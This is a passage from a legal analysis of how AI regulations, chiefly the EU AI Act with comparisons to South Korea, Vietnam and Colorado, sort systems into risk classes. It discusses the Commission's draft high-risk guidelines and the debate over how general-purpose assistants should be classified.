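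Brownsword and DiMatteo do not say that the old classes will always be enough. They think it is harder to tell whether an innovation is disruptive than to revise the classes afterwards. Computer programs were disruptive in ways that could be hard to see, while cryptoassets may be less disruptive than people claim.

The best objection is that broad wording moves the dispute from whether a law covers something to what the law means. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, compare four rules for a park: no AK-47s, no guns, no weapons, and no activities that might hurt others. Each is less likely than the one before to miss a new danger, but the last leaves it unclear whether visitors may play cricket. Broad wording also shifts power from legislators to the judges, officials and companies that interpret it. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from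 liability for what their users post, is meant to protect free speech, but Airbnb invoked it against local restrictions on short-term lets.

A vague class is close to what Kaplow calls a standard, because the legislature has put off the expensive work of deciding what belongs in it. Lawmakers who choose such a class to avoid gaps therefore give up some of the savings that justified having a class. Crootof and Ard point out, though, that broad wording doesn't have to be vague. A ban on noise above 50 decibels at night applies to leaf blowers, stereos and machines not yet invented, and anyone with a sound meter can check compliance. Broad classes work well when lawmakers can define them by a measurable effect. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which depends on "significant generality", provides no such test.

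Some inventions also create ambiguity in words that had seemed clear. Until in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two different women, so a law that gave custody to the "mother" became ambiguous. The treatment also produced frozen embryos, and a divorcing couple in Tennessee went to court over theirs. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that the embryos were neither persons nor property, two of the broadest categories in law, and decided the case by weighing the couple's interests.

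Bennett Moses concludes that careful drafting can't remove uncertainty caused by unforeseen changes. A legal system also needs courts, agencies and law reform bodies that keep the law up to date. Broad classes can reduce how often these bodies have to act, but someone still has to notice the new case and have the authority to deal with it.

### What legal classes are for

Critics usually consider a classification faulty if one thing fits two of its classes, and some legal scholars agree. Dagan quotes Peter Birks, who held that a proper classification needs categories "perfectly distinct from one another".

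Dagan rejects the comparison. He draws on the legal realists, American jurists who argued that legal doctrine alone can't settle most cases because more than one rule nearly always applies. Drawing a map doesn't move the coastline, but legal classes are human inventions that change how people behave. Dagan argues that they serve two purposes. They let people know roughly what will follow when they marry or sign a lease, and they express the law's ideals for each kind of relationship.

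Property law is Dagan's main example. Outright ownership of land mostly protects an owner's independence from strangers. Marital property treats ownership as a form of sharing, and the law of landlord and tenant falls somewhere in between. All three are "property", and that broad class is useful for asking questions, such as how far an owner may keep others out, but it is too varied to supply the answers. He therefore prefers fairly narrow classes, each built around one purpose or one balance of purposes, which is nearly the reverse of Brownsword and DiMatteo's advice. He concedes that with too many narrow classes, people would go to court over which one applied, and he offers no theory of how narrow the classes should be.

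If Dagan is right, some overlap between classes is harmless or even useful, because one situation can raise several concerns. An AI system that falls into two classes may need the protections of both, which cumulative duties provide. Where the law requires a single class, as customs law does to set a tariff, a tie-break rule can settle which one applies even though the classes overlap.

Dagan accepts overlap only while a class still gives useful guidance. Without that limit, this defence could excuse almost any muddle. The two jobs he gives classes can also conflict. Expectations depend on stable classes, but keeping classes true to their purposes means revising them, and Dagan wants major revisions to be infrequent. That may suit leases and marriages, but a class of AI systems may need revising before developers have got used to it. His examples also come largely from private law, where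 judges can adjust a class during a dispute. But an AI provider needs to know which documents to prepare and which tests to run before it starts selling.

For AI, then, the defenders must show either that misfits are few or that repairs deal with them at a tolerable cost. To show that misfits are few, they must compare the number of disputed systems with the number of all systems classified. Counting lawsuits isn't enough, because systems that are easy to classify rarely reach a court. The cost of repairs includes duplicated duties, the time and money spent on rulings and amendments, and any harm done in the meantime. In the hiring example, these costs would have to total less than the €6,000 per tool that the class saves.

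## Whether AI laws require one class per system

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter found general-purpose AI hard to place in any of the AI Act's four risk levels. This difficulty is a serious fault if the Act assigns every system exactly one level, but it matters much less if a system can belong to several classes at once and the duties of each apply.

### The pyramid and the articles

The Commission first drew its four-level pyramid to explain its 2021 proposal and kept it after legislators had changed the text. Systems with transparency duties form the pyramid's "limited risk" layer. Gasiola (2025), in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, suggests that the idea for the pyramid may have come from the German Data Ethics Commission, which recommended a five-level version for algorithmic systems in 2019. The Act explicitly defines only one of the Commission's four levels, "high-risk". Readers have to infer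 the others from the duties in the text.

Some of the Act's classes do exclude each other. A practice is either prohibited or allowed, and a system is either high-risk or not. But neither pair gives a piece of software a fixed class. "Prohibited" and "allowed" exclude each other only for a particular act by a particular person, as the new ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images shows. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes that precede the articles) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a customer who uses an illegally sold generator for lawful pictures does not break the ban, but one who gets round the safeguards of a lawful generator to make a forbidden picture does. The same software can therefore be illegal to sell but legal to use, or the other way round.

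High-risk status similarly depends on what a system is for and who has changed it. The European Commission's *Article 25* divides responsibility along the supply chain. Under it, a company that makes a system already on the market high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the provider of that system. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of "that specific AI system". A copy that another customer still uses for the old purpose keeps its old status.

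Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose AI systems among those that can become high-risk in this way. The recital behind it, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85*, states even more plainly that a general-purpose system can be high-risk on its own or form one part of a larger high-risk product. Only the article can create a duty, but the two texts agree. A system can be both general-purpose and high-risk because the two terms classify it by different criteria.

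The transparency duties also add to the others. The European Commission's *Article 50* attaches them to four situations:

- If a system talks directly to people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- If a system generates audio, images, video or text, its provider must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
- If a system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data, its deployer must tell the people exposed to it.
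- If a deployer uses AI to make a deepfake, or to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest, it must disclose this. The duty doesn't apply to text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

Each duty has exceptions, mostly for police work, and a system can meet none, one, or several of these conditions. Paragraph 6 of the article leaves the high-risk duties intact, so a high-risk chatbot is subject to both sets of duties. For this reason, Gasiola argues that "limited risk" isn't a risk level. Transparency duties apply to both high-risk and harmless systems that talk to people, which would make no sense if the duties belonged to a level between the two.

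The duties on general-purpose models are another set, because they apply to the model rather than the product. Under the test in the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a chat assistant built on such a model is a general-purpose AI system, but a tool that uses the same model only to sort CVs probably isn't. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to models but applies to some general-purpose systems, such as chatbots. A company that develops a model and sells a chat assistant built on it therefore has duties for both.

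A pyramid can't represent every combination of categories that a system can fall into. For any system that isn't prohibited, a provider can ask whether it is high-risk, whether it talks to people, whether it generates content, and whether it contains a general-purpose model. The answers can combine in up to 2⁴ = 16 ways, and each "yes" creates duties for somebody. For a conventional credit-scoring program, the answer might be "yes" only to the first question. For a chatbot that interviews job applicants, it can be "yes" to all four, so no single layer of the pyramid describes the chatbot.

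Some published summaries make the problem worse by adding general-purpose AI to the scale. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, list five risk categories, with general-purpose systems third, below high-risk systems and above those with transparency duties. They add that the rules for general-purpose systems are less strict than those for high-risk ones. A company that used this list to work out its duties could conclude that a general-purpose system can't be high-risk, which contradicts Article 25. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's main work, an attempt to certify an emotion-recognition program. *EU AI Act unpacked #2* (2024), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, avoids the error by putting systems and models in separate rows, with three categories for systems and two for models.

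### Gasiola's yes-or-no questions

Gasiola replaces the pyramid with a decision diagram. Once a provider knows that its product is an AI system and that the Act applies, the diagram works roughly like this:

1. Does the system fall under a prohibited practice? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does an exception apply? If not, the practice is illegal. If the exception allows a very risky use because its benefits are greater, the system is high-risk. If the exception only marks where the ban ends, go to question 3.
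3. Is the system a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and does the product need a third-party assessment? If so, the system is high-risk.
4. Does Annex III list its use? If not, the system is minimal-risk.
5. Does it pose a significant risk of harm? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it is what Gasiola calls "non-high-risk".

Gasiola's example is a system that decides which applicants a university admits. No prohibition covers it, and it isn't a regulated product or part of one. Annex III lists university admissions, so the answer depends on question 5. The order of the questions matters because the exemption for systems without a significant risk applies only to the Annex III route. A provider whose system is high-risk under question 3 can't avoid that classification by showing that it is safe.

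The pyramid has no place for "non-high-risk" systems. The provider of one must document its assessment and register the system, which is more than the Act requires for a minimal-risk system and much less than it requires for a high-risk one. Even the bottom layer carries some duties, since all providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the 2026 amendment softened this duty, they had to ensure that understanding.

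The pyramid also omits the two kinds of exceptions in question 2. The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola considers a system used for those reasons still excessively dangerous but worth having. The Act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of their personality. A system that predicts crime by other means is not banned, because it lacks the feature that made the practice unacceptable, but it may still be high-risk.

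Gasiola would automatically class the medical emotion-recognition system as high-risk, so that a very dangerous system could not drop straight to minimal risk. This proposal is sensible, but it isn't in the Act, since the European Commission's text of Article 6 contains only the product route and the Annex III route. In this example the result will often be the same, because Annex III covers emotion recognition anyway. The results differ if the provider claims that its system poses no significant risk, because Article 6 allows that claim for an Annex III system and Gasiola's rule would not.

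Gasiola holds that each system must have exactly one risk level, because the level determines which rules apply. On this reading the Act contains a one-class scheme, but only for risk, and the transparency and model rules operate alongside it. The number of risk levels is also disputed. The pyramid and Gasiola's diagram each have four, but not the same four. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists three, leaving out both "limited risk" and "non-high-risk". The disagreement does little harm as long as everyone agrees on the duties, because the name of a level doesn't change whether a provider must register its system.

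Cumulative duties should lead to complaints about duplication, and the 2026 amendment contains some evidence of this. A medical device that uses AI may have to meet similar requirements under both the AI Act and device law. In the amendment's recitals, legislators asked authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". They also gave the Commission power to limit particular AI Act duties for certain products where the other law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has to identify these products and duties one by one, so companies may have to keep duplicating work for some time.

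### The duties for a hiring chatbot

Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot that interviews job applicants at a supermarket chain. The chatbot asks about their experience, scores the answers and recommends whom to invite. It runs on a language model that the firm licenses from another company. The firm starts selling it in January 2028, when all the duties below will apply under the current timetable.

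The chatbot has no prohibited function and isn't a safety component, so whether it is high-risk depends on Annex III. *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian communications regulator RTR, confirms that Annex III includes systems intended to screen or filter job applications. The firm might argue that the chatbot only does preparatory work because a manager makes the final choice. That argument fails if the chatbot profiles applicants, and scoring people on their suitability for a job is very likely to count as profiling. The chatbot is therefore high-risk. It also talks to people and generates text, so two of the transparency duties apply.

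| Who | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Document the model's training and testing; explain its abilities and limits to firms that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | It provides a general-purpose model |
| Model company and software firm | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm will receive | The model is part of a high-risk system |
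| Software firm | Manage risks; check data quality; keep technical documents; build in event logs and human oversight; make the system accurate and secure | It provides a high-risk system |
| Software firm | Make sure applicants know they are talking to AI; mark the generated text | The chatbot talks to people and generates text |
| Supermarket chain | Use the chatbot correctly; monitor it; assign people to oversee it; check any input data the chain controls | It deploys a high-risk system |
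| Supermarket chain | Tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them; inform affected workers and their representatives; explain a decision to someone entitled to an explanation | It uses the system to make decisions about people at work |

The duties on the model company come from two parts of the Act. Those in the first row apply whatever its customers do with the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the company's documentation must help firms that build on the model to understand it and meet their own obligations. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The written agreement in the second row is required only because the software firm has put the model into a high-risk system. Suppliers of free, open-source tools don't need one, but that exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

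Most of the duties fit together because they fall on different companies. The software firm can test whether the chatbot marks down applicants with foreign names, while the supermarket can make sure that a manager reads the recommendations before rejecting anyone. Some duties are similar. The chatbot's design should make clear to applicants that it is a machine, and the supermarket should tell them that a high-risk system will help decide the outcome. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's guide, confirms that the employer's notice does not replace the Article 50 duties. Applicants learn something different from each message, though the companies might sensibly put both on the same screen.

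The example becomes harder with more companies. A fourth company might adapt the model to recruitment before the software firm licenses it, or supply the questions and the scoring method. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. Cumulative duties solve the problem of a product that fits two classes, but they don't settle which of several companies has the information needed to carry out each duty.

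The firm's duties depend on timing, because the transparency duties began 16 months before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems. If the firm had started selling the chatbot in October 2026, it would already have had to tell applicants that they were talking to AI. It would not yet have had to manage the risk that the chatbot treated some of them unfairly, although discrimination law would still have applied. During those 16 months, "limited risk" described the Act's requirements for such a chatbot fairly well, but only because the stricter duties had not started.

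The supermarket might instead buy no recruitment product and ask a general chat assistant to score the applications. If this changes the assistant's intended purpose, Article 25 makes the supermarket the provider, with the same high-risk duties as the software firm. The assistant's original provider must normally hand over technical documents, explain known limitations and give access for testing. But it owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. The supermarket could then have little of the information it needs to fulfil its duties. Whether the assistant was high-risk from the start is a separate question, which depends on paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines.

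### South Korea, Vietnam and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also allows classes to overlap. An AI system is "high-impact" if it operates in a listed area, such as health care, energy, transport, hiring or lending, and could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. "Generative" AI is any system that produces things such as text, sound or images by imitating the data it has learned from. The hiring chatbot is generative and could also be high-impact.

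A company that offers high-impact or generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses AI. If the product is generative, the company must also label the output. If it is high-impact, the company must have a plan for managing risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. A single product could fall into all three classes.

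Under the Korean law, a company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. The ministry can consult a committee of experts. Under the implementing decree, it has 30 days to reply and can extend this by another 30. The procedure helps settle doubtful cases caused by vague wording, since people can honestly disagree about words such as "significant". The ministry doesn't have to choose between "high-impact" and "generative", because a system can belong to both classes. The procedure could greatly reduce a small company's need for legal advice, but its value depends on how consistently the ministry answers and whether it publishes enough of its reasoning for others to follow.

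Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, comes closest to requiring one class per system. It sorts AI systems into three risk levels. A high-risk system could do significant harm to life, health, people's legal rights or important public interests. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk. The provider chooses the level before release and can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance if it can't decide.

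The definitions of the upper two levels can still overlap. The hiring chatbot might unfairly deny someone a job, and it might also lead an applicant to believe that a human is asking the questions. Since the levels form a scale, the natural reading is that the provider should choose the higher one. This loses little, because Vietnam puts its transparency duties in a separate article and a high-risk chatbot must still identify itself as AI. The law also keeps its list of forbidden acts separate from the three levels. Vietnam's scale is therefore exclusive in the same limited sense as the European one, in that each system has only one risk level but other duties can also apply.

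Colorado has abandoned risk levels. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, imposed duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those that made or substantially influenced important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It also required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, whether or not the system was high-risk. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties started. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

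The replacement covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences one of these important decisions. It drops the old law's risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Companies must instead give people notice, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The hiring chatbot would be covered if its scores materially influenced who got an interview, but a chatbot that only told applicants the shop's opening hours would not. Coverage depends on the technology's role in a decision, so the underlying model's other uses don't matter. Companies can still disagree about how much influence is "material".

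The four laws compare as follows:

| Law | Are the classes exclusive? | Are they exhaustive? | Who can amend them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk levels are; transparency and model duties add to them | Yes, through a residual class with almost no duties | The Commission can change the uses in Annex III and the conditions for exemption; changing the prohibitions takes a new law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No; a system can be both high-impact and generative | No; a system can fall outside every special class | The government can add high-impact areas by decree; other changes take a new law |
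| Vietnam's AI law | The three levels are, if the higher one prevails; transparency duties add to them | Yes, through the low-risk class | The prime minister sets the list of high-risk systems; changing the levels takes a new law |
| Colorado's 2026 law | There is only one main class, which a system is either in or out of | No; other technology is simply outside the law | The legislature |

Under Article 6, the Commission may add or loosen a condition that lets Annex III systems escape high-risk status only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence". It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change to the conditions may lower the overall level of protection, so the Commission can't change them simply to relieve companies of a burden.

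None of these laws makes a company choose between calling its system general-purpose and calling it high-risk. But each contains at least one yes-or-no question with expensive consequences, which gives companies a reason to prefer "no". Gasiola, Cen and Zufall warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider or deployer chooses how to measure a system's risk, or alters the features that regulators measure, so that the system falls into a lower class. They describe this as a danger, not as something they have observed. The danger is greatest where companies assess their own systems, as they do under the Annex III exemption. Letting classes overlap does not prevent it, because a provider that avoids high-risk status also avoids the duties attached to that status, whatever other duties it has.

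## General-purpose tools and the high-risk class in Europe

Under the AI Act, a general chat assistant is high-risk from the day it goes on sale if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The Act doesn't make clear what the intended purpose is when the provider advertises the assistant for almost everything. The European Commission gave an answer on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which have three parts, on general principles, regulated products and the uses in Annex III. Most of the dispute about general-purpose tools concerns paragraph 12, in the part on general principles.

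The Commission's draft guidelines missed their original deadline of February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy's guide for companies, *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, predicts that the national authorities that enforce the Act will start from the Commission's reading. A company that classifies its system differently will need to have its reasons on file.

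### How the Commission reads a provider's intentions

Paragraph 10 restates the Act's definition of intended purpose and contrasts it with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. If a company sells an assistant only for planning lessons and a teacher marks exams with it, the marking may be foreseeable misuse, but that doesn't make the assistant high-risk.

In paragraph 11, the European Commission tells providers to describe their system's functions and intended use unambiguously. A provider that intends its system for several settings should describe them, so that it can check whether any of them is on the high-risk list. In the part on Annex III, the Commission classifies a system as high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, even if its other purposes are harmless. The provider has to determine this before it starts selling the system,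 even if nobody has yet used it for the listed purpose.

Paragraph 12 applies these principles to systems with many purposes. A provider, or an inspector checking the provider's decision, would go through it roughly like this:

1. Collect everything the provider has written about the system, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents.
2. Check whether these materials present the system as useful across a wide range of settings and tasks. If they describe one narrow job, compare that job with Annex III and stop there.
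3. If the materials are broad, look for limits. Unless they consistently restrict the system or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, and the system is high-risk.

The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. It's unclear whether feasibility is a condition or only makes the conclusion more likely. If it isn't a condition, a broadly advertised assistant could count as intended for a task it can hardly perform. This matters little for current chat assistants, because they can attempt most of the written work on the list.

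A disclaimer doesn't help if the provider's other materials contradict it. The terms of service are evidence of what a company intends, but so are its advertisements, its worked examples and the customers it targets. A company that tells teachers its assistant will mark their exams evidently intends that use, whatever its terms say. The Commission therefore expects a provider to state limits clearly and concretely, and to repeat them across all its materials. Without this rule, any provider could leave the high-risk class by adding a sentence to its terms, which is what Boine and Rolnick expected to happen under the Council's draft of May 2022.

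Under paragraph 13 the provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise. A provider in doubt can ask those authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk. Unlike the South Korean rules, the draft sets no deadline for a reply.

### One assistant sold in three ways

Exam marking is a good test of paragraph 12 because the Commission explains in detail which kinds of marking are on the list. It treats summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk, but not formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they learn. A system that proposes marks for a weekly quiz is covered if the quiz counts towards the final grade, while a tutoring program that corrects practice exercises is not. A study assistant that reports on each student's progress may start out as formative, but the Commission considers it high-risk if its reports also help the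 teacher decide end-of-term grades.

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant that can compare an exam script with a marking scheme and suggest a grade, although the company never trained it specially for this. The three cases below differ only in the company's materials.

The company promises that the unrestricted version will help with anything at work, school or home. Its terms and instructions don't mention exams, but the presentation is broad and sets no limits, and anyone could foresee that teachers will try marking with it. Under paragraph 12, this assistant is therefore high-risk. By the same reasoning, its intended purpose also includes sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness. The company would then face the difficulty that Boine and Rolnick described, of preparing for too many uses at once.

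In the disclaimed version, the company's terms forbid customers to grade students with the assistant, but its advertisement shows a teacher using it to grade final exams. This version is also high-risk, because the advertisement promotes the use that the terms forbid. The case would be harder if the advertisement promised only to "take the pain out of marking". That could mean writing comments on practice essays, which is formative and therefore allowed. The Commission gives no example of such an advertisement, and careful inspectors might disagree about it.

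For the limited version, the company states in its terms, instructions, technical documents and advertising that nobody may use the assistant to decide or propose marks that count towards a grade. Its examples for teachers show lesson plans and comments on practice work. The company excludes the other uses in Annex III in the same way, which is tedious but possible because the list is closed, so this assistant is not high-risk. A school that uses it to mark final exams may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

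The same software is therefore high-risk under two sets of materials but not under a third, as critics of fixed categories predicted. The different treatment would make sense if a clear ban on using the software for grading led schools to buy another product for that purpose.

Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider describes its software's limits, and the Commission doesn't require the software to refuse uses outside those limits. A teacher who pastes thirty student scripts into a version with such limits will get the same marks as from the unrestricted one, without the testing that the Act requires for a marking tool.

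### Objections and a defence

Business groups think the Commission has gone too far. When the consultation on its draft guidelines closed in July, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that these groups were concerned the draft would put general-purpose AI in the high-risk class.

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, makes this complaint most bluntly in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It argues that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. BSA wants a system to stay outside the high-risk class if its provider presents it as general-purpose and makes clear that it wasn't designed for specific high-risk uses. If a customer then chooses a high-risk use, BSA regards that as a change to the system's intended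 purpose, which would make the customer responsible under Article 25. Its practical reason is that providers may be unable to control or even see what their customers do.

This reading of the Act is hard to sustain because a system can be both general-purpose and high-risk. BSA's view of Article 25 also fits the disclaimed version of the assistant poorly, because a school that marks exams with a product advertised for marking exams hasn't changed the product's purpose.

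BSA has a better case on the unrestricted version. The company didn't invite anyone to mark exams with its assistant, and the school knows far more about its students and what the marks will decide. But the company knows more about the assistant, and a school that took on the duties could be as short of information as the supermarket in the hiring example. BSA would give the work to whoever chose the risky use, and the Commission to whoever can examine the system, but neither the school nor the company can do all of it alone.

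BSA also asks the Commission for examples of contract terms and documents that would limit a general-purpose system "consistently" enough. The request is fair, since the draft's chapter on intended purpose contains no examples. BSA wants similar certainty for regulated products, and thinks it should be enough to state in the contract or product documentation that nobody should rely on the system for a safety function.

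The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) argue in their consultation response, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. If a use can count as intended partly because the provider could have foreseen it, it is hard to see how misuse remains a separate category.

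A use still counts as misuse if the provider has consistently excluded it, but it counts as intended if the provider has left it open under a broad sales pitch. The distinction therefore depends on what the provider failed to exclude. The provider of the unrestricted assistant may never have thought about exams, yet under paragraph 12 its silence counts as an intention. This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the use a provider has specified in its own materials. The Commission can answer that "anything you do at school" specifies marking in a general way. A court could accept either argument.

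DIHK adds that providers can't define every use in advance, particularly as some AI systems keep adapting after release. It also points out that if a system's original purpose is unclear, it will be difficult to tell later whether someone has changed that purpose. DIHK asks for sample wording, a self-assessment template, examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, and a checklist of the minimum information a provider must give. These would help small companies, which are less likely to have lawyers who specialise in the Act. They would also let a company copy approved wording into its terms and keep selling the product as before, so inspectors would still have to read its advertisements.

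Abel Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, accuses the industry of attacking a rule the Commission didn't write. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of about 180 members that advises the Commission. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are also members. In Dantas's reading, paragraph 12 classifies systems as high-risk if companies present them as able to do anything and don't genuinely limit their high-risk uses, rather than classifying every capable system that way. It also sets out how companies can avoid that classification.

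Dantas also argues that providers can restrict how their products are used. Companies already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can block other uses too. A provider can therefore comply for the high-risk parts of its system, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that actually blocks high-risk uses. In Dantas's view, it can't sell an unrestricted assistant without meeting the high-risk duties.

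The comparison with bombs is imperfect because a request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable from its words. A teacher who asks for comments and a mark on an essay may be preparing a practice exercise or deciding a final grade, depending on how the mark is used. An assistant that refused all such requests would also block the formative uses that the Commission leaves unregulated. Complying only for the high-risk parts is difficult too, because the Act classifies whole systems. The simplest way to do so may be to sell schools a separate, tested product and exclude grading from the general one.

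None of this undermines Dantas's reading of paragraph 12, which requires providers to describe limits but doesn't require perfect refusals. But Dantas wants a real exclusion, and the Commission's test is looser than that. From a student's point of view, paragraph 12 may demand too little, because a company with consistent paperwork can leave the high-risk class while its assistant still marks exams for anyone who asks.

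Dantas advises the Commission to keep paragraph 12 and apply the high-risk and systemic-risk rules in parallel, the first because of what people use a system for and the second because of how capable its model is. This fits the Act, which adds duties on models to duties on systems. But Dantas worries that the systemic-risk rules rely too heavily on companies to report on themselves. Dantas also thinks providers who consider a listed use harmless should argue for changing the list, which Article 7 allows. AI marking, for example, might be fairer than present methods if schools did it carefully, and Dantas would like providers to make that case openly.

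The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes meetings of the Advisory Forum on 16 November and of the AI Board, where the member states sit, on 18 November, but mentions no final text from either. The Commission had promised to consult the Board again before adopting the guidelines, but the Board's next meeting is not expected until early March. Unless the Commission has already consulted the Board, or does so between meetings, it will struggle to adopt the guidelines this year. As of early December 2026, paragraph 12 still appears to be a draft.

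### What the exceptions take out of the class

A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status under the four conditions in Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls a filter. Gasiola's decision diagram reduced this step to whether the system poses a significant risk of harm. In the draft, the Commission bases the answer only on the four conditions. A system that meets one of them may count as posing no significant risk, even if some risk remains. If a system meets none, its provider can't avoid high-risk status by showing that it is safe.

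The Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. To qualify, a tool must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It may sort school applications by the year group applied for, which is a narrow procedural task, but it may not rank documents or label them "useful" or "less useful". It may polish work that a person has finished, but not produce a substantially different answer. A tool that compares a completed decision with earlier ones may point out a discrepancy, provided that a person then reviews the case properly. A tool that does preparatory work for an assessment may look up the relevant law or guidance, but may not recommend a result in the case.

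The draft's examples from education show where these lines fall:

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes marks for exams that count towards a final grade | Yes | It evaluates learning outcomes, a listed use |
| Gives students feedback on their pronunciation | No | Teachers don't base grades on it |
| Checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous questions | No | It improves work the teacher has finished |
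| Calculates a weighted average of the year's marks | No | This is a narrow procedural task |
| Flags a sudden change in a teacher's marking for someone to review | No | It detects a departure from an earlier pattern |
| Suggests questions a teacher could ask to judge a student's readiness for a course | No | It prepares for an assessment the teacher makes |
| Watches students for cheating during an exam | Yes | This is a separate listed use |
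| Checks homework for plagiarism | No | Students did the work outside a supervised test |

The boundaries of the high-risk class do not always match the risk of harm. A false accusation of plagiarism over a coursework essay can damage a student as badly as a false accusation of cheating in an exam, but only the exam software is high-risk. The Commission bases this distinction on the wording of Annex III, which covers cheating "during tests". This reading gives companies a clear answer but leaves a student accused over an essay without the protection of the high-risk duties.

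The exceptions are narrower still because they exclude systems that profile people. The Commission defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their behaviour or performance at work. All AI is automated, so a provider only has to check whether the system processes personal data and whether it does so to evaluate someone. An assistant that marks a named student's exam probably meets both conditions. The exceptions therefore mostly cover tools for the clerical work around a decision, while tools that evaluate people remain high-risk.

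The exemptions are of little use for a general assistant. It can check a teacher's exam paper for unclear wording, which would be exempt, and then mark the students' answers, which would not be. If its intended purpose includes both uses, the first is unlikely to exempt the second.

Some examples in the draft are hard to reconcile. One tool looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. The Commission treats this as profiling, so the tool is high-risk. But it exempts a tool that detects when a teacher gives unusually low grades. The distinction seems to be between judging a decision and judging the person who made it, but a report that lists anomalies by teacher comes close to judging each teacher.

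The Commission also wants to stop companies from splitting one high-risk system into several exempt ones. Suppose a recruitment product has one module that extracts text from CVs, another that sorts it under headings and a third that ranks the applicants. The extraction module might be exempt by itself. But if the modules together materially influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. A module can keep its exemption if it is separable and doesn't feed into the judgement of individual applicants. The Commission applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

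BSA objects that this could make the company behind the extraction module responsible for the whole product. In that passage, the Commission explains when to treat the modules as one system, but not who then counts as its provider. DIHK warns that businesses often combine agents from different sellers with open-source parts, and that a finding of profiling for the whole might make every part high-risk. Both groups complain that "material influence" is too vague. Their complaint is justified, because the phrase now determines how broad the exceptions are and whether separate modules count as one system.

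Both groups also want to widen the exceptions. DIHK would generally exempt assistive tools that stay under meaningful human oversight. The Commission disagrees, because it considers oversight a duty of high-risk systems, which can't also exempt them from the class. BSA would exempt a tool that decides whether applicants have the experience a job requires, if a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results. But if 500 people apply and the tool forwards 50, a recruiter who reads only those 50 applications won't find the good candidates it wrongly rejected.

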